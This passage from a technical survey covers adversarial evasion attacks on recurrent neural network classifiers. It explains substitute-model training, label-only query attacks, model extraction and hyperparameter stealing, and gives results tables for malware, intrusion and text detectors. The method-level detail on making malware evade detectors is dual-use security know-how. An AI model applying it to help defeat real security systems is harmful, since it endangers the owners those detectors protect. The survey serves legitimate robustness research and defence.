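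An attacker can learn the model family and hyperparameters from publications and documentation. Many of the intrusion detectors described earlier come from papers that give the cell type, number of units and window length. An attacker who knows which design a product follows can start from those values, although the operator may have changed them. Stolen training code would give the exact settings. Response times are weaker evidence. Because an RNN's running time grows with the number of steps, a response time that stops rising beyond a certain input length would suggest that the system truncates longer inputs. Network delays or other processing could hide this pattern.

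An attacker could plausibly know the weights if the developer has released the model or left the file badly protected. A detector in a car or an industrial gateway also stores its weights on hardware that an attacker can buy, but extracting them is a separate attack. If a model runs only on its owner's servers, knowledge of the weights is the least plausible assumption about the attacker.

Finally, the attacker's knowledge depends on what the target returns, which for a cloud service may be either a label or a confidence score for each class. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) rank one kind of knowledge above another when the attacker can compute the second from the first. Scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score, and the weights rank above both because an attacker who has them can run the model. Neither the architecture nor the training data ranks above the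 other, so a single scale from white-box to black-box cannot rank an attacker who has one against an attacker who has the other. Suya (2023) likewise classifies black-box attacks by several properties: how detailed the target's answers are, whether the attacker can query interactively, and the quality and amount of other data available.

Rosenberg and colleagues consider a black-box attacker unlikely to have access to the target model's scores, so their attack uses only labels. An attacker can get labels from a malware scanner by buying it and testing files on it, but may be unable to get them from a network intrusion detector, which normally sends its alerts to the defender.

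### Settings that matter for recurrent targets

An attacker can have all the weights of an RNN and still not know what it computes. In an image classifier that ends in a fully connected layer, the shapes of the weight matrices usually determine the input size. An RNN uses the same weights at every step, so they work with an input window of any length. The final layer also has the same shape whether it receives the last hidden state or the average of all the hidden states.

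An attacker can tell the cell type from the weight matrices, since an LSTM layer has four sets of weights, a GRU layer three and a plain layer one. A bidirectional network is also recognizable, because it has a second complete group of weights. But the attacker cannot tell from the weights whether a one-directional network reads its input backwards. The attacker in *Spartan Networks* who has the code but not the weights would know such settings.

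Reading direction can decide whether an attack works. The one-unit network from earlier, with w = 0.5 and the input 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, changes its output class when the attacker lowers the third input by 0.30. If the same unit reads the sequence backwards, its last state after this change is still 0.149 and the class stays the same. The derivatives for the three original inputs are then 0.952, 0.475 and 0.217, so the first input has the largest effect, and lowering it by 0.23 is enough to change the class.

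A wrong guess about pooling has a similar effect. If the unit reads forwards but averages its states, lowering the third input by 0.30 fails again, because it has to be lowered by 0.50. The cell type also matters, because gates affect how long a change lasts.

An attacker who assumes the wrong window length puts inputs in the wrong positions in the substitute model. Suppose a detector splits a log into windows of 140 calls, as Rosenberg and colleagues' does, and the attacker's substitute uses windows of 100. Call 140 is the last in the detector's first window, where it strongly influences an unpooled network. In the substitute, it is the 40th call of the second window, 60 steps from the end. If every step halves the derivative, the substitute's gradient for this call is about 10⁻¹⁸ times its gradient for the last call in the window. Rosenberg and colleagues' attack does not require knowing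 the detector's window length, but their attacker picks positions at random rather than by gradient.

The attacker may also need to know where each window begins. Longari and colleagues' predictors use a rolling window, so each message passes through every position and the starting point doesn't matter. Their autoencoder reconstructs whole windows and divides the traffic into separate blocks of 40, so each message has only one position. They chose a single window size for their recurrent models. If the substitutes used it too, both the grey-box and black-box attackers knew the window size, which those labels don't indicate.

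Truncation determines which parts of the input can affect the output. If a text classifier keeps only the first 250 words, changing word 300 has no effect. If it keeps the last 250 words of a 400-word review, changes to the first 150 have no effect. Padding can also matter. When the system adds zeros after a short text and the RNN processes them, the final word is no longer the last step before the output.

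Developers also use "truncation" for a training shortcut in which they stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. This can keep the network from learning long-range patterns and so make early inputs less useful to attack, but it does not limit the gradient that the attacker computes.

Other sequence classifiers have windows, pooling and truncated inputs too, but in an RNN these settings also change how many recurrent steps lie between an input and the output.

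### Whether to assume a fully informed attacker

The case for testing against an attacker who knows everything comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works and lacks only the key. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies this principle to machine learning and argues that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows the defence. It accepts a weaker test as an intermediate goal, in which the attacker knows the whole training process but not the resulting model. This treats the weights somewhat like a key, but keeping them secret gives little protection if an attacker can train another model on similar data and find inputs that fool both.

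Experience with image classifiers supports strict testing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven. Such defences made gradients hard to use but did not remove the adversarial inputs, so they failed once an attacker adapted to them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* explains the problem by who moves first. A defender who already knows the attack can train on its results, but a deployed defence must face attacks designed after it.

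*Wild Patterns* adds that white-box tests give an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. This is true only if the white-box attack is strong. Gao and colleagues' white-box baseline, for example, did less damage than most of their attacks that used only the target's outputs.

Critics object that these tests exaggerate the practical risk. Suciu and colleagues argue that assuming too strong an attacker misrepresents the threat, since most security-critical systems use proprietary models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, because real attackers do not have their gradients and outsiders are not meant to query them. It considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attack. It also argues that most defences against gradient attacks use a lot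 of resources for what they achieve.

Some evidence supports this view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises work in which Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that academics carried out some without malice, while others would not have served a real attacker's goals.

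However, a successful evasion raises no alarm, and an altered file does not show how the attacker chose the changes, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. An attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that one could try random changes and keep the best. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on film reviews shows how effective such a search can be when the attacker can query the target freely.

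Secrecy can still make an attack harder. In one regression test in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), an attacker without the model's prior assumptions and training data found no successful attack on the model's full predictive distribution. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) calls security by obscurity ineffective, and the regression test does not show that secrecy would stop an attacker who kept learning about the target.

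A defence that depends on secrecy can fail once someone describes it, so a claim of robustness needs a white-box test. The operator of a particular detector has the narrower task of working out what an outsider could realistically obtain. If a network detector reports only to its owner, an outsider may have a published design and some similar traffic, but none of the detector's outputs. This rules out attacks that rely on queries, but an attacker could still train a substitute model on the similar traffic, craft adversarial sequences against it, and try them on the detector without seeing its response.

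## Building a substitute when the weights are unknown

An attacker who does not know the target's weights cannot compute its gradients, but can train a substitute model to imitate the target and compute the substitute's gradients instead. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting inputs to the target. This works only if inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target.

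Few outsiders can collect enough labelled data to train a good substitute directly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), showed that about 100 examples can be enough if the attacker can get the target to label new inputs. Their attacker sees only these labels, not the target's scores.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

The attacker has to decide which new inputs the target should label. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose them, the substitute failed to learn. They had more success with the substitute's own Jacobian, in a procedure they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

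1. Collect a small set S of realistic inputs.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute that suits the type of input.
3. Submit the inputs in S to the target and record the label y that it gives each one.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labels.
5. For every x in S, compute the substitute's Jacobian J(x) and add the input x + λ sgn(J(x)[y]) to S.
6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

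J(x)[y] contains the derivatives of the substitute's output for class y, and λ sets the step size. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but its purpose here is to find informative training data.

Suppose the substitute is the one-unit network from earlier and the target labels the sequence 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 "positive". All three derivatives of the last state are positive, so with λ = 0.1 the new sequence is 0.3, 0, 0.4. The substitute's last state rises from 0.29 to 0.44, so the new sequence is further from the decision boundary. With λ = −0.1 the last state would fall to 0.12, and the attacker would learn more from the target's label about where the boundary lies.

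Papernot and colleagues did get better substitutes by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. When one neural network imitated another, the two networks' agreement on test images rose from 78 to 89 per cent. Papernot and colleagues suggest a different reason for the improvement, which is that repeated steps in one direction push the inputs outside the valid range.

Each round doubles S, so n starting inputs grow to n × 2^ρ after ρ rounds. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues doubled S for only the first σ rounds, then in each later round added one new input for each of κ randomly sampled inputs. The total number of queries is then n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

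They tested the attack on a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. The classifier was 94.97 per cent accurate. Starting from 150 images, the substitute was only 81.20 per cent accurate, but the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images altered to fool the substitute. Starting from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a trackpad, the substitute was 67.00 per cent accurate and the target misclassified 78.72 per cent. About 5 percentage points of each misclassification rate are errors that the target would have made anyway. An inaccurate substitute can therefore still provide useful gradients. In a test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced images that transferred about as well as the others' or better.

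Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little. But in one of their tests on digits, substitutes with convolutional layers had transfer rates of 61 to 76 per cent, compared with 43 to 54 per cent for those without.

### The recurrent version

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same procedure against the malware detectors described earlier, which classify windows of 140 system calls. Their substitute was a GRU with 64 units. The recurrent targets had 128 units per layer, and most used other cell types. They trained the substitute with Adadelta and the neural targets with Adam.

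The attacker started with 70 call sequences from the same source as the test data and doubled the set five times, giving 70 × 2⁵ = 2,240 training sequences. The target models were trained on about 324,000. The attack was weaker when the attacker started with 50 sequences or stopped one round earlier, and more data did not improve it.

The augmentation step suits images better than system calls. Rosenberg and colleagues represent each call as a one-hot vector and use a step size of 0.2. With only three types of call, a step could turn (0, 1, 0) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), which does not represent any call. As with words, rounding gives back the original symbol, so the attacker gains no new data. The published algorithm submits the altered vectors to the target unrounded, which is possible for researchers who run the target themselves but not for an outsider who can submit only programs. The attack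 therefore requires more access than the label "black-box" suggests. The same difficulty would arise with a classifier of words or log entries.

For the second stage, Rosenberg and colleagues use the insertion attack described earlier, with the Jacobian of the substitute in place of the target's.

### Results against fourteen classifiers

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the attack on 18,000 malicious programs. The success rate below is the share of detected programs that the target classified as benign after the attack, averaged over three runs.

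| Target | Accuracy before attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 97.90% | 100.0% |
| Bidirectional plain RNN | 95.58% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 98.26% | 99.99% |
| Two-layer LSTM | 97.90% | 99.31% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.90% | 93.48% |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM | 98.02% | 96.26% |
| GRU | 97.32% | 100.0% |
| Bidirectional GRU | 98.04% | 95.33% |
| Fully connected network | 94.70% | 95.66% |
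| 1D convolutional network | 96.42% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 98.90% | 99.44% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.10% | 71.45% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 86.18% | 70.90% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 89.22% | 69.73% |

The algorithm checks the target after every insertion and stops only when the target classifies the window as benign, so these are not one-shot transfer rates. If the first added call fools the substitute but not the target, the attacker adds another. An attacker who cannot see the target's output, such as the outsider facing a private network detector, would have to stop when the substitute was fooled, without knowing whether the target was too. Rosenberg and colleagues give no success rate for that case, although they present their results as evidence of transfer between recurrent models.

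Against the LSTM, the attack added fewer than two calls per program on average, or 0.0017 per cent of an average sequence of about 100,000 calls. The detector flags a program if it flags any of the program's windows, and the attacker has to add at least one call to each flagged window. If the figure is accurate, the LSTM had flagged an average of fewer than two of each program's roughly 700 windows.

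The bidirectional LSTMs and GRU were the hardest recurrent targets to evade. The substitute read its input in only one direction, so its gradient may have missed some of what affected these networks' outputs. But reading direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded 99.90 per cent of the time on the plain bidirectional RNN.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success on traditional models to decision boundaries that differ more from the GRU's. This explanation does not account for the random forest, which the attack evaded 99.44 per cent of the time even though it is also very different from a GRU.

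When the attacker wrongly assumed a window of 100 calls instead of 140, success against the LSTM fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. The attack depends little on the window length because it chooses positions at random and corrects its mistakes by checking the target. A wrong guess could still reduce success for an attacker who picks positions by gradient and gets only one attempt.

### Learning what to insert

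Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, trained a second network to choose the insertions. This generator is an LSTM that reads the original sequence and, after each call, outputs either a call to insert or a "null" symbol for no insertion.

Training the generator requires passing the gradient from the substitute back through the inserted calls, but choosing a discrete call blocks it. Hu and Tan use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the one-hot vector of the chosen call with a similar vector of fractions, such as (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) instead of (0, 1, 0). The target labels the version with real calls, and the substitute learns to predict that label from the version with fractions. The generator learns to lower the substitute's probability of "malicious". An extra term in the generator's loss rewards null symbols, which reduces the number of insertions.

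The substitute is a bidirectional LSTM with attention, so it averages its hidden states using a weight it computes for each step. It is meant for attackers who do not know the target's reading direction or pooling. Attention with equal weights is the same as mean pooling, and attention with all the weight on the last step uses only the last hidden state.

They tested six targets. The table gives the share of malicious test sequences that each one detected.

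| Target | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | 90.74% | 11.95% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, last state | 90.93% | 0.95% |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 93.53% | 1.36% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, mean pooling | 92.51% | 1.67% |
| LSTM, attention | 92.45% | 0.51% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, attention | 92.99% | 3.03% |

Once trained, the generator alters a new sequence in a single pass without checking the target, so these results are closer to one-shot rates than Rosenberg and colleagues' results are. But the generator learned from the target's labels throughout training, and Hu and Tan tuned its settings separately for each target.

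The dataset was also very small, with only 180 programs, of which 36 were for testing. About 25 of those 36 would have been malicious, so each would account for about 4 percentage points of the detection rate. Yet the detection rates go as low as 0.51 per cent, so Hu and Tan must have counted something other than whole programs, perhaps sections of a sequence or several random outputs for each program.

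Rosenberg and colleagues compare their 99.99 per cent success rate with the 88 per cent achieved against Hu and Tan's first LSTM. They attribute the lower rate to the null symbols, which only the substitute receives. But the two experiments used different data, and only Rosenberg and colleagues' attack could check the target and try again, so the comparison does not show which way of choosing insertions is better.

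### Attacks without a substitute

An attacker who can query the target may not need a substitute. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses only the target's labels. It inserts up to 70 calls at random positions in a window, then removes half of the additions at a time while the target still classifies the window as benign, putting some back if it has removed too many. Because of the halving, the number of queries per window grows only logarithmically with the window's length. The added calls come from a network trained to generate sequences like those of harmless programs.

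Against the LSTM, this attack averaged 142.9 queries per program, compared with 2,258.4 for the earlier attack with a substitute. However, it succeeded 87.96 per cent of the time, while the earlier attack succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time. It also lengthened the sequences by 22 per cent, whereas the earlier attack barely lengthened them.

The query comparison assumes that the attacker trains a new substitute for every program. Training took 2,240 labels, which leaves about 18 queries for the attack itself. If the attacker reuses the substitute, the earlier attack needs fewer queries in total from about the 18th program onwards. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that an attacker usually wants to disguise only one program, and that a service may block anyone who sends thousands of queries.

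In the later paper, when the attacker added random calls one by one and checked the LSTM after each, only 21.25 per cent of attacks succeeded within 200 queries. Repeated checking alone therefore cannot explain the earlier 99.99 per cent success rate, and the substitute's gradient must have contributed a great deal.

The two linear models and the boosted trees were again the hardest targets, with success rates of 59 to 60 per cent. This attack uses no substitute model, so a mismatch between substitute and target cannot explain the lower rates. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that each call has little weight in a linear model. That may be right, but it does not explain the result for the boosted trees.

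They also measured how much the target's confidence score helps. The table shows success rates against the LSTM for attacks that start with many insertions and then reduce them.

| Added calls | Target returns | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Label | 39.49% | 42.25% |
| Random | Score | 69.28% | 79.71% |
| Resembling a harmless program | Label | 82.21% | 87.96% |
| Resembling a harmless program | Score | 84.77% | 97.53% |

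When the attacker saw only labels, choosing plausible calls roughly doubled the success rate. Rosenberg and colleagues generated these calls with a network trained on 3,000 harmless sequences, so data can partly make up for the missing scores. They also adapted an image attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input. It did much worse, succeeding only 16.46 per cent of the time even with scores, 200 queries and plausible calls, because an attacker cannot change a call slightly.

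Attacks on text have developed similarly. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) credits Maheshwary and colleagues with the first label-only attack on text, which used a genetic search, and describes saving queries as the main aim of later methods. In *LBA* (2026), Guo, Zhong and colleagues criticise those methods for settling on one word at a time and never reconsidering it. Their attack starts from a text with enough random synonyms to fool the target, then repeatedly proposes another synonym at one of the changed positions. It estimates how promising each proposal is from the text's quality and from how often changes at that position have fooled the target before. It queries the target only for the proposals it accepts. Their targets include the transformers BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, so their results provide little evidence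 about recurrent classifiers.

*SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that even the improved methods need more queries than an attacker can usually make, and favours attacks that rely on transfer.

### Copying a recurrent model

Some attackers want the substitute itself as a product, because copying a model, known as model extraction, is cheaper than collecting the data to train one. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes between attacks that use the target's outputs, related data, physical traces of the computation, or exposed gradients.

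In *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) studied what an attacker gains when an RNN returns an output at every step. Their target was an LSTM that classified handwritten digits by reading each image as a sequence of 28 rows of pixels. They split 55,000 labelled images into five parts, trained the LSTM on four and gave the attacker the fifth.

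The attacker first compares the LSTM's output after each row of the image with the correct labels. Takemura and colleagues call a step with high accuracy a "leaky time". The LSTM's accuracy began to climb at about the 21st row and exceeded 90 per cent after the 26th, before it had read the whole image. For a plain RNN in the same role, the climb began later, at about the 25th row.

The attacker then trains a plain RNN, first on the correct labels and then on the LSTM's scores at a leaky step. The attacker divides the scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when T is 1, but 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29 when T is 16. The higher temperature makes the ranking of the less likely classes have more influence on training, so the substitute learns which digits the LSTM scores similarly.

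With T = 16, the plain RNN reached 97.5 per cent accuracy from 20 per cent of the images, slightly above the LSTM's 97.3 per cent. Using the LSTM's outputs at the 21st row gave about 95 per cent. Takemura and colleagues say that the attacker could not reach 97.5 per cent if the target returned only its final answer.

Some of the copy's accuracy came from the 11,000 correct labels the attacker also had, rather than from the target. The target LSTM may also have been easy to beat. When the attacker trained an LSTM instead of a plain RNN, the copy reached 99.69 per cent accuracy with a quarter as much data as the original, which suggests that the original was poorly trained. The LSTM substitute needed about 500 images to reach 90.3 per cent, compared with 1,375 for the plain RNN.

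Takemura and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that forecasts air quality from the previous 72 hours. Here the attacker's records contain the correct next value, so the target's forecast adds less. They used the forecast mainly as a benchmark, adding a loss term that penalises the copy until its error is sufficiently low compared with the target's. A copy trained on three months of data explained 87.2 per cent of the variation in the test data, against 89.9 per cent for a target trained on ten months. The result depended on which three months the attacker had.

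These experiments measured accuracy but did not test whether adversarial sequences transferred from the copy to the original. The MetaMind experiment showed that accuracy does not reliably predict transfer.

An attacker can copy some feed-forward networks much more closely. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes how to recover a functionally equivalent network from labels alone when its units compute max(0, a), known as ReLU. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, and the attacker can work out the formula for each region from points on the decision boundary. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Standard LSTMs and GRUs use curved functions such as tanh, so the method does not apply to them directly.

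### Inferring the architecture and hyperparameters

An attacker could also try to discover the target's settings before choosing a substitute. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to predict how another model was built, using that model's answers as input. To produce examples, they trained 10,000 small digit classifiers with different settings, which took 40 days on one graphics card, and then submitted the same 100 images to each.

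The method used the answers to predict 12 attributes, including the activation function, number of layers, optimiser, batch size and amount of training data. Its average accuracy was 73.4 per cent with ordinary images and 80.1 per cent with images optimised to reveal differences, compared with 34.9 per cent for guessing. With the optimised images, it identified the optimiser 79.3 per cent of the time and the batch size 54.3 per cent, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

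These results depend on the target returning a probability for every class. When it returned only the most likely digit for ordinary images, accuracy fell to 39.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. Accurate classifiers usually agree on the most likely digit, so it reveals little about how they differ.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether knowing a model's family helps an evasion attack. With 100 queries, they correctly identified a large image classifier's family, out of five, 90.4 per cent of the time. Altered images made for the predicted family fooled the target 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for images made for several families at once. Knowing the family for certain would have raised the success rate only from 85.7 to 86.2 per cent.

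Oh and colleagues tested their method only on convolutional image classifiers. An attacker could try it on RNNs by training many with different cell types, pooling, reading directions and window lengths. *DREAM* (2024) points out that the example models also need the same training data as the target, and proposes instead using data from other sources that share some of the target's classes.

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recover λ, the weight on a penalty for large parameters during training. (This λ is unrelated to the step size λ above.) The attacker must know the training data and the learning algorithm, and must know or first steal the model's parameters. Training minimises loss + λ × penalty, so the gradient of this sum is zero at the minimum, and the attacker can solve for λ. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)², the penalty is w² and training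 has produced w = 2, then 2(2 − 3) + λ × 2 × 2 = 0, so λ = 0.5. A real model has one such equation for each of its many parameters, so Wang and Gong find the λ that fits them best.

For several kinds of regression, their estimates were within 0.01 per cent of the true value. They also tested logistic regression, support vector machines and three-layer neural networks, but no recurrent models, and left architecture, dropout and batch size to future work. The error grows as the parameters move away from an exact minimum, so the method would probably be less accurate for an RNN whose training stopped early. λ is also of limited use for evasion, since an attacker who has the parameters can already compute the gradients.

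An attacker who can take physical measurements of the hardware can learn more about a model than its answers reveal. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) measures the magnetic field near a graphics card while it processes a query. A bidirectional LSTM divides the signal into the steps of the computation and identifies the type of each layer, and other networks then estimate the layer's settings. The layer types listed in the paper include recurrent ones. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) recovers the activation function, the number of layers and neurons, and the weights of networks running on two kinds of microcontroller, using only physical measurements and some known inputs or outputs. If this method also worked on a recurrent detector running on such a chip, an attacker who had the device would not need a substitute.

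## Which missing knowledge weakens an attack most

An attacker who trains a substitute may lack the target's weights, training data, architecture or hyperparameters. To measure how much each gap weakens the attack, an experiment has to change one of these and keep the others fixed. Only a few studies have done this with recurrent networks, and their results agree only in part.

### The cost of missing only the weights

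Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights because training starts from random values. An attacker who knows everything about the target except its weights can train a second network with the same design and data, and attack that one.

In speech recognition, a targeted attack can fail just because the attacker doesn't know the model's weights. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) describes a test on recognisers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values. None of the thousands of altered recordings produced the attacker's chosen phrase on another recogniser. Recordings also failed to transfer between recognisers trained with the same seed, apparently because other parts of training were random too. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites earlier work that lists recurrence and vocabulary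 size as factors limiting transfer between speech models.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that similarity between models matters most. It suggests that the failed recordings were fitted too closely to one recogniser. It points to CommanderSong, an attack that allows for random noise and whose recordings transferred from an open-source recogniser to a commercial one. Carlini and Wagner's recordings are consistent with this view, since slight noise could change their transcripts even on the recogniser they were made for.

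A targeted attack sometimes loses less than this. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic from classifiers, succeeded 89 to 94 per cent of the time on the substitutes used to train it. Its success rate was 5.8 to 14.4 percentage points lower on independently trained classifiers of the same architecture. This result is not specific to recurrent classifiers.

An attack can lose some of its effect even between two copies of the same model trained from different random starts. This loss has to be subtracted before measuring the effect of any other missing knowledge. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained two such copies of each target, attacked one, and tested the altered texts on the other. They used the share that fooled the second copy as the target's base transfer rate.

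They explain the need for this with an example. Suppose target A has a base rate of 90 per cent and target B 60 per cent, and texts made on substitute C fool A 70 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. The mismatch lowers the rate by 20 points on A but only 10 on B, so C suits B better. The raw rate is higher on A because A is easier to fool.

### Text classifiers with one setting changed

Yuan and colleagues compared 63 classifiers. Sixty were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or convolutional networks, with different numbers of layers, kinds of input and word embeddings. The other three were BERT and two related models. The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts from each of two datasets, AG News and a set of film reviews, using PWWS and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, both restricted to WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech. They then tested 500 of the successful adversarial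 texts on the other models.

The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate when the substitute differed from the target in one respect. Tokenisation is how a model splits text into units, such as words or characters.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
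| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the losses are much smaller for the genetic attack. An attacker who used it would have gained little from knowing any of these settings. The small losses do not necessarily mean that the genetic attack transferred well, because an attack that rarely works even between twins has a success rate that cannot fall much further.

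With PWWS, not knowing the weights probably weakened the attack more than any of the four mismatches. On AG News, the raw transfer rate between models with different tokenisation averaged about 29 per cent. Adding back the 28.6 points lost to that mismatch gives a base transfer rate of a little under 60 per cent. Since every text in the sample had fooled the model it was made on, a different random initialisation alone lowered the success rate by roughly 40 points. This is an estimate, because the raw rates also average over other differences between the models.

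Tokenisation matters because it determines how changing a word alters the input. A word-level network looks up an unrelated row of its embedding table for the new word, while a character-level network receives a new string of letters, some of which may be familiar. On AG News, adversarial texts crafted against word-level networks fooled character-level ones about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for texts crafted against other character-level networks.

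A wrong guess about the embedding can even help the attacker. When targets had learned their word embeddings from a random start, attacks succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time using substitutes whose embeddings also started randomly, and 48.1 per cent using substitutes that started from the published GloVe embeddings.

The next table shows raw transfer rates between architectures for PWWS on AG News. Each rate is an average over all the other settings, so the 44.8 per cent between LSTMs is not the rate for models with identical designs.

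| Texts made on | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts transferred better from the BERT family to LSTMs, fooling them 35.7 per cent of the time, than from LSTMs to the BERT family, where the rate was 19.0 per cent. The BERT models are harder to fool in general, but this explains only part of the difference. Using texts made on the other family instead of the target's own lowered the success rate by 20.6 percentage points for BERT targets and 9.1 for LSTM targets. Architecture may not be the only reason, since the BERT models also split words into smaller pieces and were pre-trained on large amounts of text. Yuan and colleagues observed that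 BERT models rely on more of the words in a text, so changing a few has less effect.

Reading direction mattered less. Using an LSTM against a bidirectional LSTM cost 2.6 points, and the reverse cost 6.1.

All 63 classifiers had the same training data, so these comparisons do not show what an attacker loses by having different data. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested an attack that needs the training data but no substitute or queries. They counted how often each word in the training set occurs with each label, then replaced words with synonyms more typical of a different label. With up to 30 per cent of the words changed, the attack fooled the LSTMs on 45.1 per cent of AG News items and 87.3 per cent of film reviews. PWWS, which queried the LSTMs directly, succeeded on 64.1 and 95.2 per cent.

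Replacement rules derived from six neural networks did better than word counts, fooling the LSTMs on 75.9 per cent of news items and 95.3 per cent of reviews, again without queries. Replacing "keep" with "preserve" and "President" with "Chairman" in one news item fooled all 63 classifiers. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the process for a different task, judging how two sentences relate, the rules fooled three models that had not been used to derive them 68 to 74 per cent of the time. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can therefore improve the odds of success by using several substitute models, though the gain levelled off at about six.

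As with other synonym attacks, some of these successes may come from substitutions that change the correct label. For example, one of the rules for positive film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre".

### Car networks with different data

Longari and colleagues varied the training data as well as the architecture. They tested six intrusion detectors for car networks. Four predict the next message: an LSTM and a GRU, each in a short version with two layers and a long version with four. The fifth, CANdito, is an LSTM autoencoder that reconstructs a whole window of messages. The sixth is a small feed-forward autoencoder that processes one message at a time.

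Most of the results come from ReCAN, a set of recordings from one car to which Longari and colleagues added five kinds of simulated attack:

- The fuzzy attack sets signals to random values.
- Continuous change moves one signal gradually to a random value.
- Change to minimum moves it gradually to zero.
- Masquerade replay overwrites messages with older ones.
- Injection replay inserts older messages among the current ones.

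The attacker then alters the malicious messages until the substitute no longer flags them. One of the three methods, L2 BIM, takes repeated gradient steps of a fixed Euclidean length.

On continuous change, L2 BIM lowered the short LSTM's detection rate by 46 points when the attacker had the detector itself. The same altered messages lowered the rates of the other three predictors, trained on the same data, by 24 to 31 points. When the attacker trained a short LSTM on different data, the target short LSTM's detection rate fell by only 13 points.

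Comparing different targets can mislead, so the next table uses only the short LSTM as the target. It shows how many points the LSTM's detection rate fell under L2 BIM with each kind of substitute.

| Simulated attack | Target itself | Long LSTM, same data | Short GRU, same data | Short LSTM, different data | Long LSTM, different data | Short GRU, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | 22.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
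| Continuous change | 46.3 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Change to minimum | 34.7 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 35.1 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| Masquerade replay | 18.6 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Injection replay | 45.1 | 25.1 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |

In every row except change to minimum, having the wrong data hurt the attacker more than having the wrong predictor, though the difference was negligible for the fuzzy attack, where little transferred. When the data differed, matching the target's architecture gave no consistent advantage. Cell type had no consistent effect either, since the short GRU was a better substitute than the long LSTM for injection replay but a worse one for masquerade replay.

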